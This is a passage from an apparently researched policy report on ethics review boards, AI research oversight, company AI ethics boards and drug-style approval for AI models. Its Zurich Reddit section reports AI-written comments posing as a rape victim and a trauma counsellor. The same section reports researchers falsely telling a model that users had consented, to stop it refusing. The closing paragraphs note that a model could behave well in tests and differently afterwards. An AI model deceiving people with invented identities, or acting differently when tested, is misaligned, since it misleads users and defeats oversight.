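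Inspectors mainly look for breaches of procedure. In the FDA's warning letters, the most common problems were poor minutes and missing written procedures. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* argues that a board could pass an inspection while approving studies that put patients at unreasonable risk. This seems right, since a board can properly document a bad decision. Penalties are also rare. Over the twelve years, the FDA restricted the work of eight boards, and OHRP restricted none.

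According to GAO, the agencies had not finished carrying out its four 2023 recommendations by December 2025. The FDA completed a review in May 2024 of how many boards it should inspect, but at the end of 2025 it was still writing up the steps it would take each year. It had found that commercial boards handled about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it picked for inspection. It now plans to visit each commercial board at least every five years. Doing the same for every board would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, three times the current number. OHRP had not finished correcting its data on how many studies each board reviews or working out how many inspections it needs. It said staff cuts had slowed it down.

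GAO's fourth recommendation was that both agencies convene experts to find ways of measuring whether boards protect people, and adopt them "as appropriate". The agencies held the meetings, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, although HHS had adopted no new measure. The OHRP advisory committee, which the government later disbanded, was among the groups that gave advice. Its expert volunteers had advised HHS since 2003, according to Holland & Knight (2025).

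In 1998, HHS's inspector general asked for work on measures of how well review boards protect people, and a presidential bioethics commission asked again in 2011. Throughout those years, boards could refuse or suspend any study they reviewed. The law requires boards to review studies but doesn't require anyone to show that the reviews work, so boards can hold a veto for decades without anyone measuring what it achieves.

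OHRP is now less able to find out whether review boards protect people. The National Memo's *RFK Jr. Rips Away Protection Of Human Subjects In Medical Trials* reports that OHRP's staff had fallen from 40 budgeted positions to 20 by the end of the Biden administration, and that the 2025 cuts halved it again. HHS dismissed the director, Molly Klote, in July 2025. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that she had just arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for someone to study parts of the revised Common Rule. The office has gone about a year without directors for policy, compliance or education, according to PureSource News.

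A serious investigation can take a lot of staff time. In 2021 OHRP learned that a participant in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. Its staff investigated and found wider failures, including in how the institute's board reviewed research. Lisa Buchanan, who then ran the compliance division, estimated that the investigation took 60–70% of their time, according to a story republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

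### Deaths that review did not prevent

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare liver disorder that he controlled with diet and drugs. In September 1999 he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. It was a safety trial, and nobody expected it to help him. Researchers infused a modified virus into his liver, and he died four days later. The university's review board, the FDA and an NIH committee had all examined the trial beforehand. FDA investigators later found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. The consent form also left out the deaths of monkeys that had received a related treatment.

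In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old who worked at Johns Hopkins University, volunteered for a study of how normal lungs keep their airways open. She inhaled a drug called hexamethonium and died of lung failure about a month later. Neither the researcher nor the review board had found papers from the 1950s that linked the drug to lung damage. An earlier volunteer had developed a cough, but the researcher had not reported it to the board. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins for several days. It criticised the university's boards for approving most new studies without discussing them individually at a meeting.

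Both boards had the authority to stop these studies but lacked the information that would have given them a reason to. In other cases the information was available. Kutz describes a man who died in Texas in 2002 during a trial of an antipsychotic drug, after 22 days of fever, kidney failure and other symptoms. The drug's warning label listed some of these dangers, but the board failed to make sure participants heard about them.

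A board can also know about a risk and accept it. The New York Times reported that Advarra approved a drug trial with a plan not to tell volunteers if their genes made brain injury from the drug more likely. Of the 274 volunteers with those genes, two died and more than 100 others had bleeding or swelling in the brain. Advarra pointed out that ethics boards in other countries had also approved the plan.

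These cases show that review can fail, but not how often it does. Millions of Americans join trials every year, and no one has counted the deaths that boards have prevented.

### The cost of too much caution

Boards and regulators can also do harm by obstructing useful work. The best-known example is a programme to prevent infections in Michigan's intensive care units. Doctors often put a tube into a large vein, and bacteria can follow it into the blood. Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins and colleagues gave hospitals a short checklist: washing hands, cleaning the patient's skin with antiseptic, using full sterile coverings, avoiding the groin, and removing the tube as soon as possible. In 2006 they reported that the average infection rate had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of tube use within 18 months.

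The Johns Hopkins board had decided that the project did not need its review. After a complaint, OHRP concluded in 2007 that the project was research on people, so a board should have reviewed it and considered whether patients needed to consent. The hospitals stopped collecting data. The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande attacked OHRP's decision in *The New York Times*, and in early 2008 OHRP said the work could continue because the hospitals were now applying a proven method and no longer experimenting.

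Doctors could keep washing their hands throughout the dispute, so it is hard to say how many infections the halt caused. The study also had no control group, and when English hospitals later tried a similar programme, researchers concluded that much of the improvement was probably part of a wider trend. The halt was still a strange use of a system meant to protect patients, since the checklist carried almost no risk. The federal office and its definition of research were mostly at fault, because the local board had let the project go ahead.

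Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer, argues in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) that such cases are part of a pattern. Around 2000, federal officials suspended research at several leading universities. In Whitney's view, boards then became preoccupied with protecting their institutions from another shutdown. They demanded more paperwork and longer consent forms, which delayed useful research without making participants much safer.

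Delaying a trial can lead to many deaths when the treatment works. In a large trial published in 1988, aspirin combined with a drug that dissolves clots cut deaths in the five weeks after a suspected heart attack from 13.2% to 8.0%. If 100,000 patients a year would have received the combination as soon as the results came out, a six-month delay would have led to 100,000 × 0.5 × 0.052, or 2,600, more deaths. That is an upper estimate, because doctors rarely change their habits immediately. Review might also save lives by improving a trial that would otherwise have given the wrong answer. But Whitney has a point about incentives, because people at Johns Hopkins knew who Ellen Roche was when she died in a study there, while nobody can identify the patients who died because a trial finished late.

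### Effects that leave no record

Defenders of review boards reply that most of the benefit comes before a board sees anything. A researcher who expects questions about liver damage adds blood tests to the first draft of the study plan. Another drops an idea for a risky experiment on prisoners because no board would allow it. The first study goes through without changes and the second never reaches the board, so neither appears in the records as a success. A board that approves almost everything might be useless, or it might have taught researchers what not to propose.

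This is a good reason not to judge boards by how many studies they refuse, but it doesn't show that the hidden benefit is large. There may also be hidden harms. A researcher who expects a year of arguments might give up on a valuable study, and that would leave no record either.

Some of this could be measured. While revising the Common Rule, federal agencies considered a central database of injuries to participants, which might have allowed comparisons between boards. They dropped the idea after commenters objected that the data would come from studies too different to compare. The most direct method that GAO lists is to send boards mock studies with known flaws and see which flaws they catch. If the boards knew about the programme in advance, the tests wouldn't require a forged medical licence. The results would show how well boards spot dangers in written proposals, but not how many bad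 ideas researchers abandon before writing them down.

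## Has the review-board model worked for AI research and AI companies?

Most AI work never reaches a review board with the power to stop it. American law requires review only for certain research on people, and technology companies that set up their own boards have mostly kept the right to ignore them. But a panel at Stanford University can hold up grant money, and committees at some hospitals and financial firms can reject an algorithm. Nobody has measured how much harm these panels and committees prevent.

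### Gaps in the Common Rule

The Common Rule covers human-subjects research that a federal agency conducts or pays for. It defines research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a human subject as a living person whom the researcher interacts with or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. The rule doesn't cover a company that uses its own money to test two versions of a chatbot on its customers. The company could also argue that it only wants to improve its chatbot, not to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The FDA's rules cover some privately funded studies, such as a trial of software that diagnoses cancer, but no equivalent rules apply to most product testing.

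University research on AI often escapes review for a different reason. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that boards like Stanford's don't treat a project as research on human subjects if its topic is an algorithm and not human behaviour, even if police might one day use the algorithm to pick faces out of a crowd.

Research can also endanger people who are not its subjects. HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* discusses people who are exposed to a study's risks but don't meet the legal definition of a subject. A pedestrian on a street where a university is testing a self-driving car would be one.

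Even when a board does review an AI study, Section 46.111(a)(2) of the rule excludes much of what worries people about AI from its review. In Heidelberg University's copy of the text, a board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. Suppose researchers pay 200 biology students to plan a laboratory procedure, and give half of them a chatbot to find out whether it makes growing a dangerous virus easier. The board would check the students' pay, privacy and consent. If the chatbot helped a great deal, someone could later use that knowledge to harm people outside the study, but the board is not supposed to weigh that danger.

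The same paragraph of the rule lets the board count the importance of the expected knowledge in a study's favour, so distant benefits can help to justify a study even though the board can't count distant harms against it.

One defence of the exclusion is that board members have no special skill at predicting how society will use a discovery. If they could weigh effects on public policy, they could also block a study of policing or abortion because they disliked where the results might lead. These are good reasons to keep a hospital committee out of politics, but much weaker reasons for having nobody consider the possible consequences of the virus study.

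Medical AI can reach patients without board review, even though hospitals already have boards. A developer can train a model on old patient records without names, which generally doesn't count as research on human subjects, and a hospital can then start using the model as a routine improvement to care. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on the records of about 27,700 patients. It missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis. The Common Rule did not require such a test before hospitals adopted the program.

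Some specialists want boards to consider longer-term effects. *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges* (2024), which concerns portable brain scanners that rely on AI, urges boards to assess the scanners' impact on society as well as on the people scanned. A board could give advice about the impact on society, but it would have a weak basis for refusing a study on those grounds, because the rules exclude long-range effects from its review.

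### The Facebook emotion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds. An algorithm hid some posts with positive words from one group and some posts with negative words from another. According to Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users, Faces Blowback*, the company wanted to know whether emotions spread between users online as they do in person. The experiment found that they did, slightly. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand they wrote.

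When the results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014, many users were furious that nobody had asked their permission. Facebook argued that users had agreed to experiments by accepting its terms of use, according to The Cornell Daily Sun (2014).

Jeffrey Hancock, who co-wrote the paper, was a professor at Cornell University, which had a review board. He had taken part in early discussions with Facebook, helped to analyse the results and worked on the paper. The board still decided that no review was needed, because Facebook had run the experiment independently and Hancock had seen only results, not users' data. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study’s Authorship and Review* (2014) reproduces Cornell's statement. The decision may well have been correct under the rule, but it meant that an academic could help before and after an experiment on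 nearly 700,000 people while the only review board involved never considered the experiment itself.

The journal's policy was to publish only research that followed the Common Rule. In an expression of concern, which Retraction Watch quotes, the journal acknowledged that a private company had no obligation to follow the rule.

A board might have approved the study anyway, since the rule allows research without consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impractical otherwise and a few other conditions are met. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues made this point in *Nature* in 2014. They also warned that the outcry could lead companies to do such research in secret, because companies routinely test changes on their users and this one had drawn anger by publishing its results. The warning seems fair, since mandatory review of published studies alone would give companies a reason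 to publish less.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A university review board did examine the next experiment to cause a comparable scandal. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum forbids undisclosed AI comments.

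Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 surviving comments from 33 accounts. For each post, AI models wrote sixteen possible replies, another model picked the most promising, and the system posted it after a random delay. Some replies drew on a profile of the person who started the discussion, including guesses at their age, sex, ethnicity and politics. In about 43% of the comments, the accounts claimed a first-hand identity or experience. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

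The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Their instruction to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, presumably to keep the model from refusing the task. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* published the instruction.

The ethics committee of Zurich's arts and social sciences faculty had reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four related studies. It called this one "exceptionally challenging" and made three recommendations:

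- The researchers should give a better justification for their approach.
- They should inform participants as much as possible.
- They should comply fully with the platform's rules.

If the researchers had followed the third recommendation, they could not have run the experiment in that forum without permission. But the university told 404 Media that the committee's opinions are not legally binding. Swiss law requires a cantonal ethics committee to approve research on disease and on the human body, but not experiments in political persuasion. The faculty committee could not forbid the study or stop it once it had begun.

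The committee may not have known what it was reviewing, either. According to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program*, the approved plan was for values-based arguments, and the researchers then went further. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university says the lead researcher left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its staff or students were working on it at the time. That account is hard to reconcile with the university's formal warning to the principal investigator.

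The forum's moderators complained and asked the university to block publication. The university replied that it had no power to do so and that blocking publication would be disproportionate, since the risks were minimal and the insights important. The researchers later decided not to publish. The committee promised a stricter process, though its role would remain advisory, and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to stricter review* (2025).

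The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), would have asked whether the study's risk was low, whether another method could answer the question, whether the answer was worth having, and whether participants would be told the truth afterwards and could withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as a researcher studying a school needs the head teacher's. But Hurst admitted that a committee might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist, which would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category. An American board with authority over the project could have made the moderators' permission a condition. It could also have suspended the study, but only after learning about the AI's therapist persona.

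*Ethical oversight in impact evaluations* (2025), a paper from development research, proposes giving advisory committees some leverage without a veto. Researchers would keep the final decision in most cases but would list and explain in their publications every departure from the committee's advice. That would discourage researchers who care about their reputation from ignoring the advice, but the Zurich team withheld its members' names, and any publication would have come after the users had been deceived.

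### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020 Stanford started the Ethics and Society Review to examine the long-range effects that ordinary review boards leave out. A university institute that funds AI research does not release grant money until the researchers have completed the review, so they can't skip it as they could a voluntary checklist.

Applicants write a statement, usually a page or more, describing the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and how they will address those risks. The institute first decides on merit which projects it wants to fund. At least two panellists from different fields then read each statement, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects and asks some of the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once. It can recommend against funding,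 but the institute makes the final decision.

Bernstein and colleagues, who run the programme, reported on its first 41 proposals. The panel asked for a response from all six large projects and from ten of the 35 small ones (29%). It eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the small projects, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

The concessions varied in strength. A team building AI tutors promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present, after the panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. Another team wanted to detect workers' stress, which an oppressive employer could abuse. It promised to explain the system's privacy protections in its papers, which might influence other designers but wouldn't stop such an employer.

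Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. Stanford CASBS's *Ethics and Society Review* reports that 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design, although with so few answers the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. All were willing to go through it again, but 37% of those whom the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if it were compulsory. In interviews covering 15 projects, four people could name something specific they had changed, including one who had switched the main research question to privacy.

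These answers are encouraging, but the researchers were judging a process that had just approved their funding, and a few had applied to the programme because of the review. Opinions about a design also do not show that it will do less harm.

By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in funding, its organisers told the National Science Foundation in a submission from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). The most common concern was bias, in 80% of the institute's projects, followed by deliberate misuse in 61%. In one case, researchers who wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realised that someone could use their tool to design poisons. The panel pressed them for stronger safeguards, and they consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists. An ordinary review board would have had no reason to see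 the project, because it involved no human subjects.

The submission describes what the panel discusses but doesn't measure whether researchers kept their promises or whether anyone was safer. The panel can use each project's annual grant report to check those promises. A study comparing the reports with the original promises would be an easy first step.

Conferences have similar leverage because researchers need to publish. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began to require a statement on each paper's broader impacts. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that ethics advisers examined 13 papers that reviewers had flagged. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the statement or remove problematic data. But conferences review research after it is finished,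 while Stanford's panel sees a project before it starts, when it is easier to change.

Researchers may also be poor judges of their own work's effects. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscientists to list the risks of their projects, including risks to society. Most listed minor hazards such as laboratory accidents, and none mentioned future effects on society. Some said they felt "out of their depth". Stanford's applicants likewise asked for more examples and guidance, so an outside panel probably adds something that a form alone would not.

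### Algorithm review boards

Some organisations have committees that review algorithms before use. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, universities, government and non-profits. Eight said their organisation had such a committee. The institutional review board at RTI International, the research institute where the interviewers worked, reviewed the questions for these half-hour interviews, but the data scientists' algorithms mostly do not get this kind of review.

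Five of the eight boards, two in finance and three in health care, could decide whether an algorithm went ahead. The other three, at a health organisation, a technology company and a government body, could only advise. Approval times also varied. In finance, low-risk models could get approval almost at once and complicated ones within a month, whereas one health organisation could take more than a year to approve tools connected to patients' electronic records.

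None of the interviewees thought an institutional review board was enough by itself to govern AI. Several pointed out that these boards deal only with research and that many data projects are exempt. The boards are also not set up to monitor a system for years after its release, when a model that once worked well may begin to fail on new patients.

Almost everyone struggled to say what success would look like. Some boards counted reviews or overdue problems, and one person suggested that not being sued was a sign. Medical research boards have the same difficulty after fifty years, so it would be surprising if AI boards had solved it. Inside a company, the lack of evidence also endangers the board. Thirteen of the 17 described tension between responsible AI and profit, and one explained that people who work on responsible AI are often among the first to lose their jobs, because the disasters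 they prevent don't appear in their performance figures.

The sample was small, and the interviewers sought out people active in the field, some of them at a conference on algorithmic fairness. The sample probably leaves out organisations that have never thought about the subject, so eight boards in 17 interviews would be a poor estimate of how common such boards are.

### Google, Axon and Meta

Three better-known boards drew their members from outside the company. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technology. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

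Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had more success at first. Its AI ethics board, founded in 2018, advised the company in 2019 not to put face recognition on its cameras, and Axon agreed. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

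The resignations may have contributed to the pause, though the plan had many other critics. But the members who resigned could not use that pressure again. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras that could recognise faces on a watch list, which ended the promise the company had made in 2019.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created a sturdier body, the Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020. The board reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep individual posts, including some images made with AI. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust to fund it, and Meta's charter for the board commits the company to carry out its ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law.

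| Question | Google's council | Axon's ethics board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the overseers? | Google | Axon | The trust formally appoints and removes members, though Meta helped to choose the first ones; the trust can't remove them for their rulings |
| Who pays? | Google | Axon | The trust, with Meta's money |
| What may they see? | Whatever Google brought to them | Products that Axon brought to them | Case files and Meta's answers to questions, some of which it declines to answer |
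| What may they stop? | Nothing | Nothing | The removal or continued display of a particular post |
| Who may overrule them? | Google | Axon | Nobody at Meta on a post; Meta can reject advice on policy |

The Oversight Board can overturn Meta's decisions about individual posts, but its authority is narrow. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven, including one about how the design of its news feed had affected the reach of Trump's posts. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. That April the board complained that Meta had acted hastily, but it could not reverse the changes.

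An equivalent board at a frontier developer might make the final decision on whether a chatbot should have refused one user's request, but only advise the company on whether to release the chatbot.

### Is a company board worth having without a law behind it?

Proposals for company review boards are older than the current AI boom. In 2013, law professor Ryan Calo suggested that companies set up "consumer subject review boards" to vet experiments on their customers. Calo later joined Axon's board and was among the nine who resigned. In *Beyond IRBs* (2016), Omer Tene of the International Association of Privacy Professionals and Jules Polonetsky of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, argued that companies needed their own ethical review of research on personal data because so much of it fell outside the Common Rule.

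Reid Blackman, a philosopher who advises companies, argued for AI review boards in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2021. Blackman's main point is that software can't settle ethical questions. For example, engineers have about two dozen mathematical definitions of fairness, and a model can't satisfy them all at once. A lending model might approve equal shares of two groups of applicants or make equally accurate predictions for both, but it usually can't do both if the groups repay at different rates. Somebody has to choose between the definitions, and Blackman thinks a committee of ethicists, lawyers and technical experts would choose better than an engineer working alone. *Ethics review of big data research* (2021) also lists mixed expertise as one of the strengths of existing ethics committees.

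The obvious objection is that such boards have the name of an institutional review board but not its legal backing. The law bars a university's president from overturning its board's refusal, but a company executive who loses an argument with the board can overrule it, stop consulting it or close it down. The name might even do harm if customers took a company's "IRB approval" to mean what it means in a hospital.

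This objection is strong against boards like Google's and Axon's, but less convincing against company boards in general, because law is not the only source of leverage. Stanford's panel relies on grant money, and Meta's board relies on a trust and a public promise. The hospitals and financial firms in Hadley and colleagues' study let their boards refuse algorithms even though no AI law required it. But these industries are heavily regulated, and several interviewees thought an existing culture of regulation helped make the boards work. A software company that set up a similar board might lack that culture.

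Much therefore depends on the details. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier divide them into five choices:

1. What the board is responsible for, which might include overseeing model releases, supporting risk assessments or hearing from whistleblowers
2. Its legal structure, and in particular whether it sits inside or outside the company
3. Who its members are
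4. How it makes decisions, and whether they are binding
5. What resources it has

These choices affect one another. Executives have less power to pressure an outside board, but it depends on them for information. An inside board knows more, though its members risk more by opposing executives. Axon's board members were well qualified, and better ones would not have helped when the chief executive announced the school drones. A contract that barred the company from announcing a weapon before the board approved it might have helped. If a board's decisions are binding, certain events, such as a planned release, must also require the company to seek a decision, or it could avoid a refusal by never asking. The board committees that companies promised under September's White House accord need the same requirement.

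A state can require review of some experiments that federal law doesn't cover. Since 2002, Maryland has required anyone who does research on people there to follow the federal rules, whoever funds the work. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued in 2014 that Facebook's emotion experiment had broken this law. A national version would bring many more company experiments before a board, but it would keep the federal rules' limits. The rules still wouldn't cover training a model without human subjects, and a board that reviewed the virus study would still have to disregard what someone might do with the results.

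## What would drug-style approval require of AI?

A review board decides whether a drug trial may go ahead, and the FDA decides whether the drug may be sold afterwards. The company must show that the drug is safe and effective before selling it. Copying this for AI would require tests that a dangerous model reliably fails and a regulator with the power to act on the results. In June 2026, a presidential order and a proposal from OpenAI both provided for government testing of frontier models, but neither gave the testers that power.

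### How a drug reaches the market

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. Human trials can begin once the FDA has had 30 days to object and an ethics board has approved the plan.

The trials usually come in three phases:

1. Phase 1 gives the drug to roughly 20 to 100 people, mostly healthy volunteers, to find out how the body handles it and which doses are harmful.
2. Phase 2 gives it to as many as a few hundred patients, to see whether it seems to work and at what dose.
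3. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients.

Only about one in ten of the drugs that enter phase 1 ever reaches the market.

If the results look good, the company submits a new drug application with the trial data, details of manufacturing and a proposed label. FDA statisticians reanalyse the data, and inspectors may visit the factory. The agency can also consult an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the drug in public and often vote, though the FDA doesn't have to follow the vote. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, which the label sets out along with the doses and risks. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company can't advertise those uses.

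Since 1992, companies have paid fees towards these reviews. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in the 2026 financial year, and fees cover roughly two-thirds of what the FDA spends on human drugs. In exchange, the agency aims to decide 90% of applications by a target date. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the target is ten months after a 60-day initial check, or six months if the drug would significantly improve on existing treatments.

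A company owes the fee whether or not it wins approval, so no single applicant can punish the FDA for a refusal by withholding payment. The industry as a whole has more influence, because it negotiates the programme's terms with the agency every five years. An AI regulator with the same arrangement might negotiate with half a dozen companies.

The deadlines may also affect safety. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data.

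After approval, companies must report side effects, and the FDA can demand new warnings, order more studies or take the drug off the market. The follow-up studies are often late. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

### Thalidomide and the burden of proof

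The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, let the government act against most medicines only once they were on sale. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But a company's application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened.

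In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe took for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. Meanwhile doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Estimates of the number of children harmed worldwide start at about 10,000. The United States had 17 known cases, some of them caused by the millions of tablets the company had given doctors for what it called testing.

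Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Since then a new drug has needed the FDA's explicit approval, whereas before, a company could sell one if the agency didn't object in time. Companies must also show that a drug works, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations". That requirement addressed a widespread problem, though it was an odd response to thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. When the FDA had experts reassess about 3,400 products it had cleared since 1938, roughly 1,050 turned out not to be effective. Companies had sold some of these for twenty years, with little reason to test whether they worked.

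The approval rule changes a company's incentives. Suppose a drug would earn $1 billion, doctors can't tell from experience whether it works, and a proper trial costs $100 million. Without the rule, the company earns the $1 billion by selling the drug untested, and a trial could only reduce its profit. With the rule, an untested drug earns nothing. If the company thinks its drug has a 50% chance of passing, a trial's expected profit is 0.5 × $1 billion − $100 million, or $400 million, so the company pays for the trial. A company that knows its drug is useless might still have a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, but that chance is worth only $25 million, which is less than the trial costs, so the company doesn't run one.

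The regulator thus gets evidence that nobody would otherwise have paid for. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) also describes a longer-term incentive. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next application.

Carpenter and Carson Ezell, also at Harvard, define *approval regulation* as requiring tests and then using the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They take no position on whether such regulation does more good than harm, even for drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs each year, though other researchers blamed part of the fall on a shortage of new scientific ideas.

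### Aducanumab: approval on weak evidence

A regulator's power to refuse approval is only as good as the standard it applies. In 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. After more data came in, one trial showed a small benefit at the high dose and the other showed none. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven members voted no, and the other was uncertain.

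The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, relying on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that researchers expect to predict a real benefit. Aducanumab clearly removed plaques from the brain, but the experts disagreed about whether this helped patients. Three committee members resigned in protest. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then decided to pay for the drug only in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

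In later trials, two related drugs modestly slowed the disease, so the FDA's theory about plaques had some merit. But the agency approved this drug before anyone had shown that it worked. An AI regulator would constantly be tempted to do the same, because it could not reasonably wait to see whether a model helped someone build a weapon and would have to judge models by surrogates such as test scores.

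### The case for an AI version

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" at a congressional hearing in 2023. Later that year the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that the most capable general-purpose models should be "safe before sale". Developers would have to prove safety at several points between early development and release. Carpenter and Ezell list other proposals that would require licences for large data centres or for training models.

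The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, studied the FDA for lessons and was most impressed by the information the system produces. Drug companies were once about as secretive as AI companies are now. To win approval, they had to document their work, and the FDA publishes some of that documentation along with its own analyses, which sometimes contradict the company's. Similar records for AI would help outside auditors, as well as investigators after something went wrong.

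AI Now also wants regulators to ask whether AI systems work. It complains that policymakers concentrate on risk and rarely demand evidence of benefits, so they can't weigh one against the other. As AI Now concedes, this is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because its maker seldom makes a specific claim that anyone could test. A chatbot company might promise only a helpful assistant, which is harder to test than a drug company's claim that its pill lowers blood pressure.

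The third lesson is that the FDA relies on others in medicine. Doctors, insurers and whistleblowers act as a further check when the FDA is too lenient, as Medicare did with aducanumab. AI has few such checks, and the person using a system is often not the one it affects. An employer who buys software to screen job applicants has little reason to complain on behalf of the people it wrongly rejects. AI Now is therefore cautious about the comparison, which seems right, because a copy of the FDA alone would lack much of what makes the FDA effective.

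### Why AI fits the model badly

Carpenter and Ezell begin with the conditions that make drug approval workable, few of which frontier AI meets. A drug is a molecule that stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. Regulators know which companies make drugs, can see when they run trials, and know most of what could go wrong. An unapproved drug is also hard to sell because insurers won't pay for it.

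**The product is hard to define.** Developers and their customers keep changing a model after its release. They can train it further on new data or connect it to software that lets it browse the web and run programs, and either change may make it more dangerous. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product. It would also struggle to combine reports from different users, because 10,000 companies may each be using a different version of a model, whereas 10,000 patients on a drug all took the same molecule. The companies that adapt a model often know too little about its inner workings to test it well.

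Approval before sale may also come too late for AI. A failed drug is harmless if it stays unsold, but thieves could steal an unreleased model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a developer should need permission to start a large training run, or even to operate the data centre.

**Regulators may not be able to assign probabilities to AI's risks.** When a drug might damage the liver, researchers know what to look for and can calculate the risk. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the true rate is probably below one in a thousand. A regulator learns much less from a model giving safe answers to 3,000 test questions, because attackers will search for questions that produce unsafe answers rather than pick them at random.

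In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be worse still, because nobody can list all the outcomes. Testers mostly study dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators' stress tests of financial institutions did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model could also learn to behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

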